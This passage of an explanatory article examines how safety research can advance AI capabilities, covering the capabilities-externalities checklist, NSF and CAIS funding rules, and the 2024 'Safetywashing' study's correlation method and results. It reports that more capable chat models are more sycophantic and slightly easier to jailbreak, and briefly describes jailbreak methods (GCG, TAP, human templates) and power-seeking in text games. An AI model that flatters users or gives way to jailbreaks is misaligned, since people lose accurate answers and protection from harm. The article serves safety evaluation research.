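Hendrycks and Mazeika completed the sheet for five existing papers as examples. One is the 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues that established adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker tries to fool a network during training so that the network learns to resist. For question 9, Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that the method lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and makes training considerably more expensive. The method therefore improves the balance between safety and capabilities, and they leave the boxes for questions 11 to 14 empty.

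They do tick question 8, which is about whether an approach trades off strongly against capability or economic value. A method that makes models less accurate easily passes the capability check, but companies have little reason to adopt it. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that this is why most real-world image classifiers don't use adversarial training. The ideal safety method under the rule would barely change capability, since a large gain would be an externality and a large loss would keep the method from being used.

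Hendrycks and Mazeika leave the boxes empty in question 10, although other researchers had found that adversarial training improved the overall performance of language models. Their reasons are that they consider this a one-off improvement with little potential for more, and that it was not part of the paper. But they recommend measuring whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities", and by that standard the language-model results count. They could still reasonably say that the effect was small.

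Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text-based adventure games. Its developers, who included Hendrycks and Mazeika, labelled actions in the games as moral or immoral to measure how agents behave. The games overlap with an existing collection, so the project added few new environments for training more capable agents. But to run their experiments in a reasonable time, the developers modified Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used software library, to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. They acknowledge under question 10 of the sheet that this "contributes to general capabilities research".

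Question 12 lists efficiency, so read literally, it requires a tick. Hendrycks and Mazeika leave the box empty because, they say, the change was a minor part of the work and other tools already gave similar speedups. They may well be right, but they treated a yes-or-no question as one about size, without stating a threshold. Neither of the two measurements would have revealed the speedup, because it did not make any model more accurate. The devil's-advocate question did reveal it, which is a good argument for having the sheet.

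### Authors grade their own work

A third example covers a method that trains anomaly detectors with examples of unusual data. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the work might improve active learning, in which a model helps choose the data it learns from. They again leave question 12 unticked, because anomaly detection and active learning had rarely influenced each other. In three of the five sheets, they describe a way the research could help capabilities and then explain why they left the box empty. For a mathematical paper on why AI agents might seek power, they answer the devil's-advocate question with "N/A".

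None of these judgements is absurd, and readers can disagree with them because the reasons are written down. But Hendrycks's main argument for a strict rule was that researchers reason in their own favour when they estimate side effects, and the sheet relies on the same people to make the same kind of estimate. A paragraph about what other people will probably do with an idea is much harder to check than an ImageNet accuracy, which somebody else can verify by running the model. The sheet also has no role for an independent reviewer.

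Sheets by other researchers vary a great deal. Hou and Green (2023) completed one for *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, a paper about aligning AI with the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world. The paper had no model or experiment, so there was nothing to measure. For question 9, they wrote that anyone improving general capabilities should first consider safety in its wider social context, and concluded that their framework promotes safety more than it hinders it. They did not compare this safety benefit with any gain in capabilities, though the gain is probably close to zero for a paper of this kind.

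*The Expertise Problem* (2022) includes a franker sheet. The paper is about learning from specialised human feedback. Its authors hoped to narrow the gap between tasks that matter for alignment and tasks with easily specified goals, where capabilities were ahead, but they were uncertain this would happen. They also accepted that better reward modelling, which trains a model to predict what people will approve of, might produce further capability gains and bring existential risk closer. Because the sheet has no pass mark, the only effect of such an admission is to make candid authors look worse than authors who mention less, which is a poor incentive for a form that depends on honesty.

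*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) answers question 9 in one sentence, which says that the authors deliberately removed all capability ideas from the paper. If they meant this literally, the rule changed what they published, an effect most forms don't have. But readers can't see what was left out, so they have to take the claim on trust. The authors also conceded that later work to make AI systems pass their checks might improve capabilities.

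*Representation Engineering* (2023) is about reading and steering a model's internal states. The defence in its sheet is that the underlying model is fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour, so general capabilities do not broadly improve. This would be a strong defence of a detector that reads a model's internal states without changing its answers. But a method that changes the answers could also change how many are right, even if the model's parameters stay the same, and only a capability test would show whether it does.

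That sheet dates from October 2023 and appears to be among the last. There is no sign of completed sheets in papers from 2025 or 2026. A few may well have been missed, because the questionnaire can sit at the back of a long paper, but they have clearly not become a routine part of safety papers.

### Checking whole research areas

Hendrycks and Woodside applied the same idea to entire fields in their fifth post. For each of about a dozen research areas, they considered how much general AI progress would help with the safety problem, and how much progress on the safety problem would help general capabilities. They call the second part a capabilities externalities analysis, and it consists of short arguments with hardly any measurements. The results differ widely between areas.

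Anomaly detection is the easiest case. Most researchers in the field try to get a better anomaly score from a finished model, which leaves the model as capable as before. Others change how the model represents its inputs, but Hendrycks and Woodside think these methods do little for general capability. They also say that anomaly detection would be far from solved even if classifiers kept improving until they reached 100% accuracy.

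Whether adversarial robustness research improves general capabilities depends on the type of data. Nearly all the methods for images leave ordinary accuracy no better. For text, automatically generated attacks also make little difference to general capability. But training on misleading examples written by hand seems to make language models more capable, presumably because difficult, well-written examples are good training material for almost anything. One project can therefore pass the strict version of the rule while another with the same safety goal fails it. A funder who approved "adversarial robustness" as a topic would miss this difference.

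The third case is automated moral philosophy, in which AI systems would help people find errors in their values before powerful technology makes those values hard to change. Hendrycks and Woodside admit that poorly directed work here could have high capabilities externalities. They want models that are superhuman at moral philosophy but not at research in general, and they advise researchers to apply existing capabilities to the problem. They argue that philosophical reasoning seems distinct from raw intelligence, since clever, educated people are not especially good at it by default. This argument is not very reassuring, because a model that learned to produce original philosophical arguments would probably be better at other arguments too. Their advice to use existing models is sounder, because it avoids training a better reasoner.

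In the post, Hendrycks and Woodside also want people to discourage work in any emerging area if it begins to contribute to general capabilities. They apply this to machine learning that helps political leaders forecast events and make decisions, an area they call tentative. An area's good rating can therefore change, so somebody has to keep checking it. Hendrycks and Woodside do not explain who would do this or how large a contribution to general capabilities would be enough to discourage the work.

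### Grants and prizes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) used a related test in its 2023 grant programme *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, which offered $20 million over two years in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF excluded proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks. A proposal to develop method Y would have been out of scope because its better detection comes entirely from better accuracy.

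People disagreed about how much more the clause excluded. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a LessWrong post announcing the programme, described the clause as explicitly ruling out all research with high capabilities externalities. A commenter replied that the wording was "importantly different". In the commenter's view, NSF had excluded only work that makes systems safer by making them less incompetent on standard metrics. The clause might still allow research that made a model more aware of its own situation, or that produced insights into models that were more useful for capabilities than for safety.

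The commenter's reading is better. NSF's clause concerns the source of a safety gain, while an externality is any other effect of the work. For example, a training method might raise the detection score five points above the usual trend and also make the model much better at planning. The detection gain would not come from higher accuracy, so NSF could fund the project despite a large externality. Read literally, CAIS's current policy for its own research has the same gap.

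NSF required every project description to cover the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and its validation, but not to estimate the effect on general capabilities, which a stricter test would need. The programme also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although Hendrycks and Woodside considered image robustness an area where researchers can easily avoid advancing general capabilities. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

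In March 2024, CAIS opened SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks. Eight winning entries shared $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, according to *AISN 53*, an issue of CAIS's newsletter. CAIS required entrants to separate safety clearly from capabilities, so that the prizes would not encourage general advances in AI. This condition applies to the benchmark itself, so a team cannot show that its benchmark qualifies by reporting two scores for one new method. The team needs results from many models, which is how Ren and colleagues tested existing safety benchmarks in 2024.

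## How the 2024 study measures whether a safety benchmark tracks capability

To find out whether a safety benchmark tracks capability, researchers need a capability score and a safety benchmark score for each of many models. Most of the work goes into producing the capability score. If the two scores rank the models in nearly the same order, the safety benchmark provides little information beyond ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues call the strength of this match the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

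Ren and colleagues released the study as a preprint and published it in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2024. The two versions use nearly the same method, but the preprint includes a few more language models and the conference paper includes two more capability benchmarks, so their figures differ slightly.

### Collecting the scores

In the preprint, Ren and colleagues analyse 26 chat models and 27 base models separately, and they report the results for chat models unless they say otherwise. A base model has only learned to continue text, and a chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The models have between half a billion and 180 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Eight of the chat models are different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5.

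Anyone can download all of these models. Ren and colleagues left out closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, partly because log probabilities are difficult to calculate for them. Many multiple-choice tests are scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, and a company may not reveal those. In an appendix, they dropped two of the capability benchmarks to add OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored clearly higher than every open model.

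The study tested each model on twelve capability benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, MedQA uses questions from medical exams, and ARC Challenge uses school science questions. MATH and GSM8K test mathematics, and BBH consists of difficult reasoning tasks. The other six (LogiQA, PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande, COPA and LAMBADA) test logic, common sense and the ability to predict how a passage continues.

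The results for chat models form a table with 26 rows, one for each model, and 12 columns, one for each benchmark. The raw percentages are hard to combine, since 60% may be an excellent score on one benchmark and a poor one on another. Ren and colleagues therefore standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the average score on a benchmark is 60% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a model that scores 70% gets a standardised score of 1.

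### Turning twelve scores into one

The study combines each model's benchmark scores into a single capabilities score using principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many related measurements. With only two benchmarks, you could plot each model as a dot on a chart with one benchmark on each axis. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, the dots form a long cloud running from bottom left to top right. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's capabilities score is its position along that direction. The calculation is the same with twelve benchmarks.

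As a formula, the capabilities score of model *i* is

*w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂

where *z*ᵢ₁ is the model's standardised score on the first benchmark and *w*₁ is the weight of that benchmark. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and the analysis finds the weights that spread the models out as much as possible. Ren and colleagues write the same thing more compactly as (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ, where *B* is the table of standardised scores and PC₁ is the list of weights. For two positively correlated benchmarks, each weight is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A model with standardised scores of 1.2 and 0.8 would then have a capabilities score of about 1.41.

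The first component captures 70.8% of the variance for chat models and 78.3% for base models. It would capture 100% if all twelve benchmarks ranked and spaced the models identically, and only about a twelfth, or 8%, if the benchmarks were unrelated. Most of the variation between these models therefore comes from some being better than others at nearly everything. The remaining 20% to 30% comes from models being good at some tasks and relatively bad at others.

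A plain average of the standardised scores would have worked almost as well as the principal component. Pairs of capability benchmarks have a mean correlation of 67.5% among chat models. If that figure comes from the same correlations as the principal component, equal weights would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70.2%, of the variance, and the best possible weights would add less than one percentage point. The choice of benchmarks is therefore a better reason to distrust the capabilities score than the use of principal component analysis.

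The chat models' scores range from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the group's average, so a negative score only means that a model is below average. Base and chat models have separate scales, so a base model's score can't be compared with a chat model's.

Most of the rankings look sensible. The three Llama 2 models score −1.86, −0.78 and 1.21, from smallest to largest. But the 72-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen1.5 scores 0.76, below the 32-billion-parameter version (0.93) and barely above a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model (0.72). Among base models, the larger Qwen scores higher than the smaller one. The chat scores may partly reflect how well a model handles the format of the tests.

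### Comparing the two orders

Ren and colleagues adjust safety scores so that higher means safer before comparing them with the capabilities score. If a benchmark gives the share of attacks that succeed, for example, they use the share that fail instead. A positive correlation then means that more capable models tend to have better safety scores.

MACHIAVELLI is a set of text-based games that measures, among other things, how much an AI agent seeks power. In the preprint, the correlation for power-seeking among chat models is −46%. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues report +46% and conclude that power-seeking declines as models become more capable. The correlations for the two other MACHIAVELLI measures also change sign but stay nearly the same size. A positive figure is supposed to mean greater safety in both versions, so one of them presumably has the scores reversed.

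The comparison itself uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here are five imaginary models and two imaginary safety benchmarks, with 1 as the lowest rank:

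| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark P | *d*² for P | Rank on benchmark Q | *d*² for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 26 |

For P, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. Only C and D swap places, so the capability ranks predict the safety ranks almost perfectly. For Q, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 26) / (5 × 24) = −0.3, so the more capable models tend to do slightly worse. Ren and colleagues mostly write these correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%, but this does not mean that capability explains 90% of the differences in safety.

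Using ranks keeps one extreme model from dominating the result. The smallest Qwen chat model scores three points below the next model but ranks only one place lower. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen and the Mistral model are also one place apart, although their scores differ by only 0.04 and a trivial change could reverse their order.

Ranks also don't show how much a safety score changes. If five models scored 70.1%, 70.2%, 70.3%, 70.4% and 70.5% on a safety benchmark, in order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, even though a company could hardly advertise the 0.4-point gain as a safety breakthrough. Ren and colleagues recognise this and describe a benchmark as suitable for safetywashing when it has both a high correlation and a steep slope, meaning that the safety score rises a lot as capability rises. But their main tables contain only correlations.

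### Training compute as a second check

A sceptic could object that the capabilities score depends on the choice of twelve benchmarks. Ren and colleagues therefore also rank the models by training compute, the total number of calculations that went into training each one, and correlate this with the safety scores. Where no public figure exists, they estimate compute as

6 × parameters × training tokens

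where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a model performs roughly two calculations per parameter to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²² calculations.

The formula counts the amount of training text as well as the size of the model. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, nearly as many as training one with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (8.4 × 10²³). In an appendix to the conference version, Ren and colleagues report that larger models do not do better on every benchmark, but that compute still tracks the capabilities score closely.

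Compute estimates were available for 21 of the 26 chat models, so the compute correlation covers a slightly different group from the capabilities correlation. It is also limited as independent evidence, because compute and the capabilities score correlate at 96.5% among base models, and two measures that agree so closely will usually give similar results when compared with anything else. The compute correlation mainly shows that the results don't depend on peculiarities of the twelve benchmarks. Compute doesn't reflect improvements from better data or training methods, which can make a model more capable with the same compute.

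### Images and calibration

For vision models, which classify images, Ren and colleagues measure capability by accuracy on ImageNet instead of a principal component. The 2022 check for single projects did the same. ImageNet accuracy is easier to understand than a weighted total of twelve tests, but using it equates general capability with one task.

The study makes another substitution for calibration in language models, using accuracy on the same dataset in place of the capabilities score. For example, it compares a calibration measure on MMLU with accuracy on MMLU. This tests whether better calibration is just higher accuracy on the same questions, which is narrower than testing whether it tracks general capability.

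### What counts as a high correlation

Ren and colleagues offer two comparisons for judging whether a correlation is high. The first is the 81.5% correlation they cite between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, which are meant to measure much the same thing. The second is the mean correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, which is 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. They argue that a safety benchmark is not very distinct from capability if it correlates with capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with one another.

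The second comparison is slightly uneven because the 67.5% comes from comparing one benchmark with another, while a capabilities correlation compares one benchmark with a combination of twelve. A combined score usually gives higher correlations because the quirks of single tests partly cancel out. The preprint also lists each capability benchmark's correlation with the capabilities score among chat models. These range from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA and average about 83%. They are slightly too high to serve as a standard because each benchmark is part of the score. Even so, a safety benchmark at 67.5% correlates noticeably less with capability than a typical capability benchmark does, though more than MATH.

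Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 40% as low. They did not derive this limit from the data or a statistical test, and 35% or 45% would have been about as defensible. A benchmark at 39% is practically indistinguishable from one at 41%, especially with 26 models. They also set no label for correlations between 40% and 67.5%, although they call one benchmark at 57.8% moderately correlated.

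A correlation of −67% is as strong as one of +67%, but in the opposite direction. It is also below 40%, and in one table Ren and colleagues group such a result with the low correlations. A benchmark unrelated to capability would have a correlation near zero.

### Choices and discrepancies

In the conference version, Ren and colleagues test how much the capabilities scores depend on the choice of capability benchmarks by leaving out one benchmark at a time, recalculating the scores and measuring how far they shift. For base models, omitting any one benchmark has at most a small effect. For chat models, only omitting BBH has a medium effect. These results are reassuring, but the test is indirect because the capabilities correlation depends on the order of the models, not on the size of their scores.

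The study also includes a more direct test, which uses separate capabilities scores for mathematics, knowledge and common sense. The general patterns hold, but some figures change a lot. AdvGLUE, a test of how well models handle deliberately altered text, has a 37% correlation with the mathematics score and a 71% correlation with the knowledge score. By the preprint's standards, the first figure is low and the second is higher than the average correlation between two capability benchmarks.

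The preprint is inconsistent about how the weights are calculated. In the main text, Ren and colleagues apply principal component analysis to the standardised scores. In an appendix, they describe Spearman correlation matrices as an intermediate step, which would mean that the weights come from the models' ranks on each benchmark. In the conference version, they explicitly use ranks to find the weights, explaining that ordinary correlations are sensitive to outliers.

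The published scores fit the appendix better than the main text. If the main text were exactly right, the variance of the models' capabilities scores, divided by twelve, would equal the reported percentage. For the 26 chat models it is about 74%, compared with a reported 70.8%, and for the base models it is about 77%, compared with a reported 78.3%. The discrepancy probably has little effect on the results, because slightly different weights affect the final correlation only if they change the order of the models.

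The other inconsistency is in the number of vision models. The main text gives 63 adversarially trained models for the robustness tests and 44 standard models for calibration, but the appendix lists 64 and 27. The first entry in the list of 64 appears to be an ordinary model without adversarial training, which may explain the extra model. The preprint does not explain why the appendix lists 17 fewer calibration models. These differences affect only the image results, because the language models have their own data.

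The two versions also differ in which tests they use to measure capability. In the preprint, Ren and colleagues examine GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a safety benchmark, since researchers use it to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the conference version, GPQA is one of the fourteen benchmarks that make up the capabilities score. Likewise, ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, is a robustness benchmark in the preprint but part of the capability measure for vision models in the conference version.

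## Which safety benchmarks turned out to track capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability. The table shows their main results for chat models, from the highest correlation to the lowest. A positive figure means that more capable models tend to get safer scores. The figures come from open models available in mid-2024 and may not hold for the far more capable models released since.

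| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Sentences written to fool models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% | 77.2% |
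| AdvGLUE | Deliberately altered text | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Text altered by stronger attacks | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of groups | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
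| BBQ, ambiguous | Stereotyped guesses | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge (three tests) | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

Ren and colleagues say developers can raise scores on the top nine benchmarks simply by making a model more capable or training it with more compute. All nine have correlations with capabilities above 40%, and the researchers call anything below that low. But AdvGLUE, Chatbot Arena and AdvGLUE++ fall short of 67.5%, the average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks. By that standard, only a third of the full list seems to measure capability.

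### Preferences, exams and misconceptions

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are common measures of alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups, and another language model grades the replies by criteria designed to match people's preferences. In Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players.

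Capable models do well on both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, as Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument about user preferences would suggest. Even without conversational training, some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, and base models' scores still have a 64.2% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena's lower correlation suggests that votes also depend on other things, perhaps tone or length. It is also based on fewer models, because some of the 26 chat models were not on the site.

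GPQA and QuALITY are the benchmarks for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. GPQA asks biology, physics and chemistry questions that remain hard even with a search engine, and QuALITY asks questions that require reading all of a long passage. When a model simply answers the questions, both benchmarks are exams. QuALITY has an 88.8% correlation with the capabilities score, about as high as that of MedQA, one of the tests used to calculate the score.

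TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so it is less obviously a test of knowledge. A model may fail because it repeats what people commonly say or because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. Among chat models, the multiple-choice form has a correlation of 81.2% with general capabilities, which suggests that knowledge accounts for most of the differences between them. The correlation is 69.7% for base models, even though one might expect them to repeat the errors in their training text however capable they are.

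Ren and colleagues also had models write their own answers to the TruthfulQA questions, which GPT-4o judged. Among chat models, truthfulness alone had a 32.8% correlation with capability. A model can score well on that measure by saying "I have no comment", which is uninformative but not false. When they counted informativeness as well, the correlation rose to 72.9%. This fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's division of truthfulness into accuracy and honesty, since knowing the answer depends on capability more than avoiding a falsehood does. But base models show the opposite pattern, with correlations of 74.7% for truthfulness alone and 49.6% for the combined measure, so the division does not explain both results.

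### Knowing what is right and doing it

ETHICS tests whether a model recognises moral norms in everyday situations. People often write about these norms, so a model that has learned more from its training text will probably know them better. Overall, ETHICS scores have an 82.2% correlation with general capabilities. The correlation is 75.0% for questions about utilitarianism but only 38.8% for those about deontology, which counts as low.

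The Sycophancy test measures how often a model repeats the answer the user seems to prefer. More capable chat models do this more often, possibly because they are better at working out what the user believes. Training on human approval may also contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the test's correlation with capability is almost the same for base models, at −65.6%.

MACHIAVELLI also measures behaviour, but its result is weaker evidence. The −49.9% correlation is for the utility score, which measures how an agent's choices affect the welfare of others. Scores varied little between models, and the two versions of the study report correlations with opposite signs. If the conference version is right, more capable models behave somewhat better in the games, and the evidence for a contrast between moral knowledge and moral behaviour comes mostly from sycophancy.

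Ren and colleagues offer the distinction between knowledge and behaviour as a possible explanation, but warn readers not to rely on it without measurements. The warning is sensible because a behavioural test can still depend on competence, for example if the agent needs to plan well to avoid hurting anyone.

### The two halves of BBQ

BBQ is a set of questions about social bias, with two versions of each situation. Suppose a grandfather and his grandson both called a computer helpdesk, and the question is which of them was bad with computers. The ambiguous version doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. The disambiguated version adds that the grandson could not find the power button. A careful reader can now answer the question, so this version mainly tests reading comprehension.

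BBQ's correlation with capabilities is −37.3% for the ambiguous version and 76.8% for the disambiguated one. The BBQ paper presented the disambiguated questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind used them as a safety metric in its report on the Gemma models, citing higher performance. This is their main example of a developer misusing a benchmark. Models that read better score higher on these questions, so a company that reports the score under "safety" is presenting better reading as less bias.

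Scores on Winogender, which tests for gender bias in how a model interprets pronouns, also track general capabilities, with a correlation of 75.6%. "Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution", the paper that introduced the benchmark, notes that a good score cannot prove that a model is unbiased.

The other bias benchmarks have low correlations with capability. CrowS-Pairs tests for American stereotypes about race, religion, disability and other characteristics. Discrim-Eval tests whether a model treats people differently by age, gender or race in decisions such as who gets a loan or an organ transplant. The correlation for CrowS-Pairs is 28.5% for chat models and −31.6% for base models. For the ambiguous half of BBQ, it is −37.3% for chat models and 30.8% for base models. Because the sign differs between chat and base models, these two results are best read as showing no clear link with capability.

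### Old attacks and new ones

Adversarial robustness benchmarks have some of the highest and some of the lowest correlations with general capabilities in the study. ANLI consists of examples that people wrote to fool the leading language models of the time, such as BERT. A more capable model gets most of them right because it understands the sentences better. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to an older language test called GLUE, with attacks aimed at BERT and a related model. The relevant parts of GLUE have a correlation of 61.7% without the attacks and 65.5% with them, so the attacks did not separate robustness from general capabilities. AdvGLUE++ uses attacks on newer models and has a lower correlation, 45.8%.

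Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Ren and colleagues tested three kinds on HarmBench, a collection of 410 harmful or illegal requests. The first was a set of 1,405 human-written templates already in circulation. The second, TAP, uses a language model to write and refine the prompts, and the third, GCG, searches for a string of text that makes refusal less likely. More capable chat models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak.

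The correlations are much stronger for base models, at −79.2% for human jailbreaks, −78.7% for TAP and −61.5% for GCG. Base models usually have little or no training to refuse, so their scores probably depend on whether they are competent enough to produce a harmful answer. Companies put different amounts of effort into making chat models refuse, which would weaken the correlation with capability. If so, the low correlations for chat models partly reflect companies' policies in 2024.

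The contrast is even larger for images. Performance on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult but unaltered photographs, has a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The correlation is −41.8% for performance under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly makes tiny changes to an image to mislead the classifier. But the two figures come from different groups of models. The ImageNet-A models had ordinary training, while the attacked models had adversarial training, often with the same design trained against attacks of different strengths. Adversarial training tends to lower ordinary accuracy, so one would expect a negative correlation in that group.

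An appendix reports a similar difference between easy and hostile conditions on RuLES, which tests whether a model keeps to a rule it has been given. The correlation with general capabilities is 41.6% for straightforward cases and 16.1% when a user tries to trick the model into breaking the rule.

### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A model gets a better safety score for answering fewer questions correctly. If correct answers raised the score instead, the biosecurity section's correlation with capability would be 87.5%, close to that of the medical exam questions in MedQA. This is unsurprising because a model that learns more biology also learns more of the dangerous parts.

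Ren and colleagues conclude that tests of dangerous knowledge, such as WMDP, are not prone to safetywashing. Making a model generally more capable worsens its WMDP score, so a company that wants a better score needs a method such as unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model. The score still has to appear alongside a capability score, because a model that knew nothing would also score well.

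"Safetywashing" also argues that greater capability does not make AI safer overall, because the same improvement that raises a model's TruthfulQA score will usually increase its knowledge of weapons. This supports the first step in Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument for the rule, that capability reduces some risks and increases others, but it doesn't show whether the total risk goes up or down.

### Why two measures of calibration disagree

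The clearest case of a misleading safety measure is the Brier score, which Hendrycks and Woodside had already advised against using to summarize calibration. For chat models answering MMLU questions, the Brier score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared (RMS) calibration error, which measures the same property on the same questions, has a correlation of only 20.1%. For image classifiers, the correlations are 98.5% and 15.2%. Ren and colleagues reversed both measures so that higher means better, as with the other safety scores.

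The difference follows from the mathematics. Suppose a model answers many questions with confidence *c* and gets a fraction *a* of them right. In the simplest form of the Brier score, a right answer contributes (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one contributes *c*², so the average is

*a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*² = (*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first term on the right, (*a* − *c*)², is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The second term, *a*(1 − *a*), is the refinement term. It does not contain the model's confidence, and it shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%. For a model with many levels of confidence, both terms are averages over those levels. RMS calibration error is the square root of the calibration term alone.

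Here are three imaginary models, each with the same confidence in all its answers:

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Strong | 95% | 85% | 0.01 | 0.1275 | 0.1375 | 0.10 |
| Strong, after recalibration | 85% | 85% | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0 |

The strong model has a much better Brier score than the weak one, even though it is overconfident and the weak model is perfectly calibrated. Its greater accuracy improves the refinement term by 0.1125, while its overconfidence worsens the score by only 0.01.

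The Brier score works well for comparing the last two rows because their accuracy is the same, so the whole improvement comes from better calibration. Ren and colleagues accept that the score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but they call it highly misleading across models. They recommend RMS calibration error for both kinds of comparison.

A model that is right 80% of the time can get a perfect RMS calibration error by claiming 80% confidence in every answer, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A more useful model might be 95% confident in half its answers and 65% confident in the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. Both have zero calibration error, but the second has a better Brier score, 0.1375 instead of 0.16. The difference comes from the Brier score's refinement term, so dropping that term also removes something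 valuable for safety.

The low correlation for RMS calibration error also varies between datasets, at 38.6% on MedQA and 47.9% on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. The PIQA figure is above the study's own limit for a low correlation, but it falls to −7.0% after temperature tuning, which rescales a model's confidence without changing its answers. The Brier correlations remain between 83% and 100% throughout. Chat models were less well calibrated than base models, with an RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average.

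### How well arguments predict the results

Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability. For most research areas, the study lists arguments by Hendrycks for and against working on them, under headings that call the arguments "dubious". In favour of adversarial robustness, for instance, he points out that resistance to poison does not make a person more intelligent. Against it, he suggests that a superintelligent system would not fall for trivial tricks. Both arguments sound plausible, but neither would have led anyone to expect the measured correlations with capability, which were 81.5% for ANLI and −28.4% for GCG.

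This is a good illustration but a weak test, because nobody wrote down predictions before seeing the results and the person who chose the arguments already considered them unreliable. The study also omits the list of arguments for hazardous knowledge because the negative correlation is obvious, so a verbal argument was correct in that case. Most of the other results are also easy to explain afterwards, but that is very different from predicting them. The wide gap between two attacks in the same field is a reasonable argument for measuring first.

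The study puts ETHICS and ImageNet-A among the benchmarks that mostly measure capability. Hendrycks was the lead author of the papers that introduced both, and Steven Basart, who shares first authorship of the study, worked on them too. Members of the team also helped create MACHIAVELLI, HarmBench and WMDP, none of which has a high positive correlation with capability. Those three are newer, so CAIS researchers may have become better at designing benchmarks that don't track capability. But they were also applying their own standard, and the results would be more convincing if outsiders had chosen the benchmarks.

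Ren and colleagues think ImageNet-A and ANLI may have measured something distinct from general capabilities in earlier models, but stopped doing so as models improved. A safety benchmark can apparently become a capability benchmark even if its questions stay the same.

### Where safetywashing comes from

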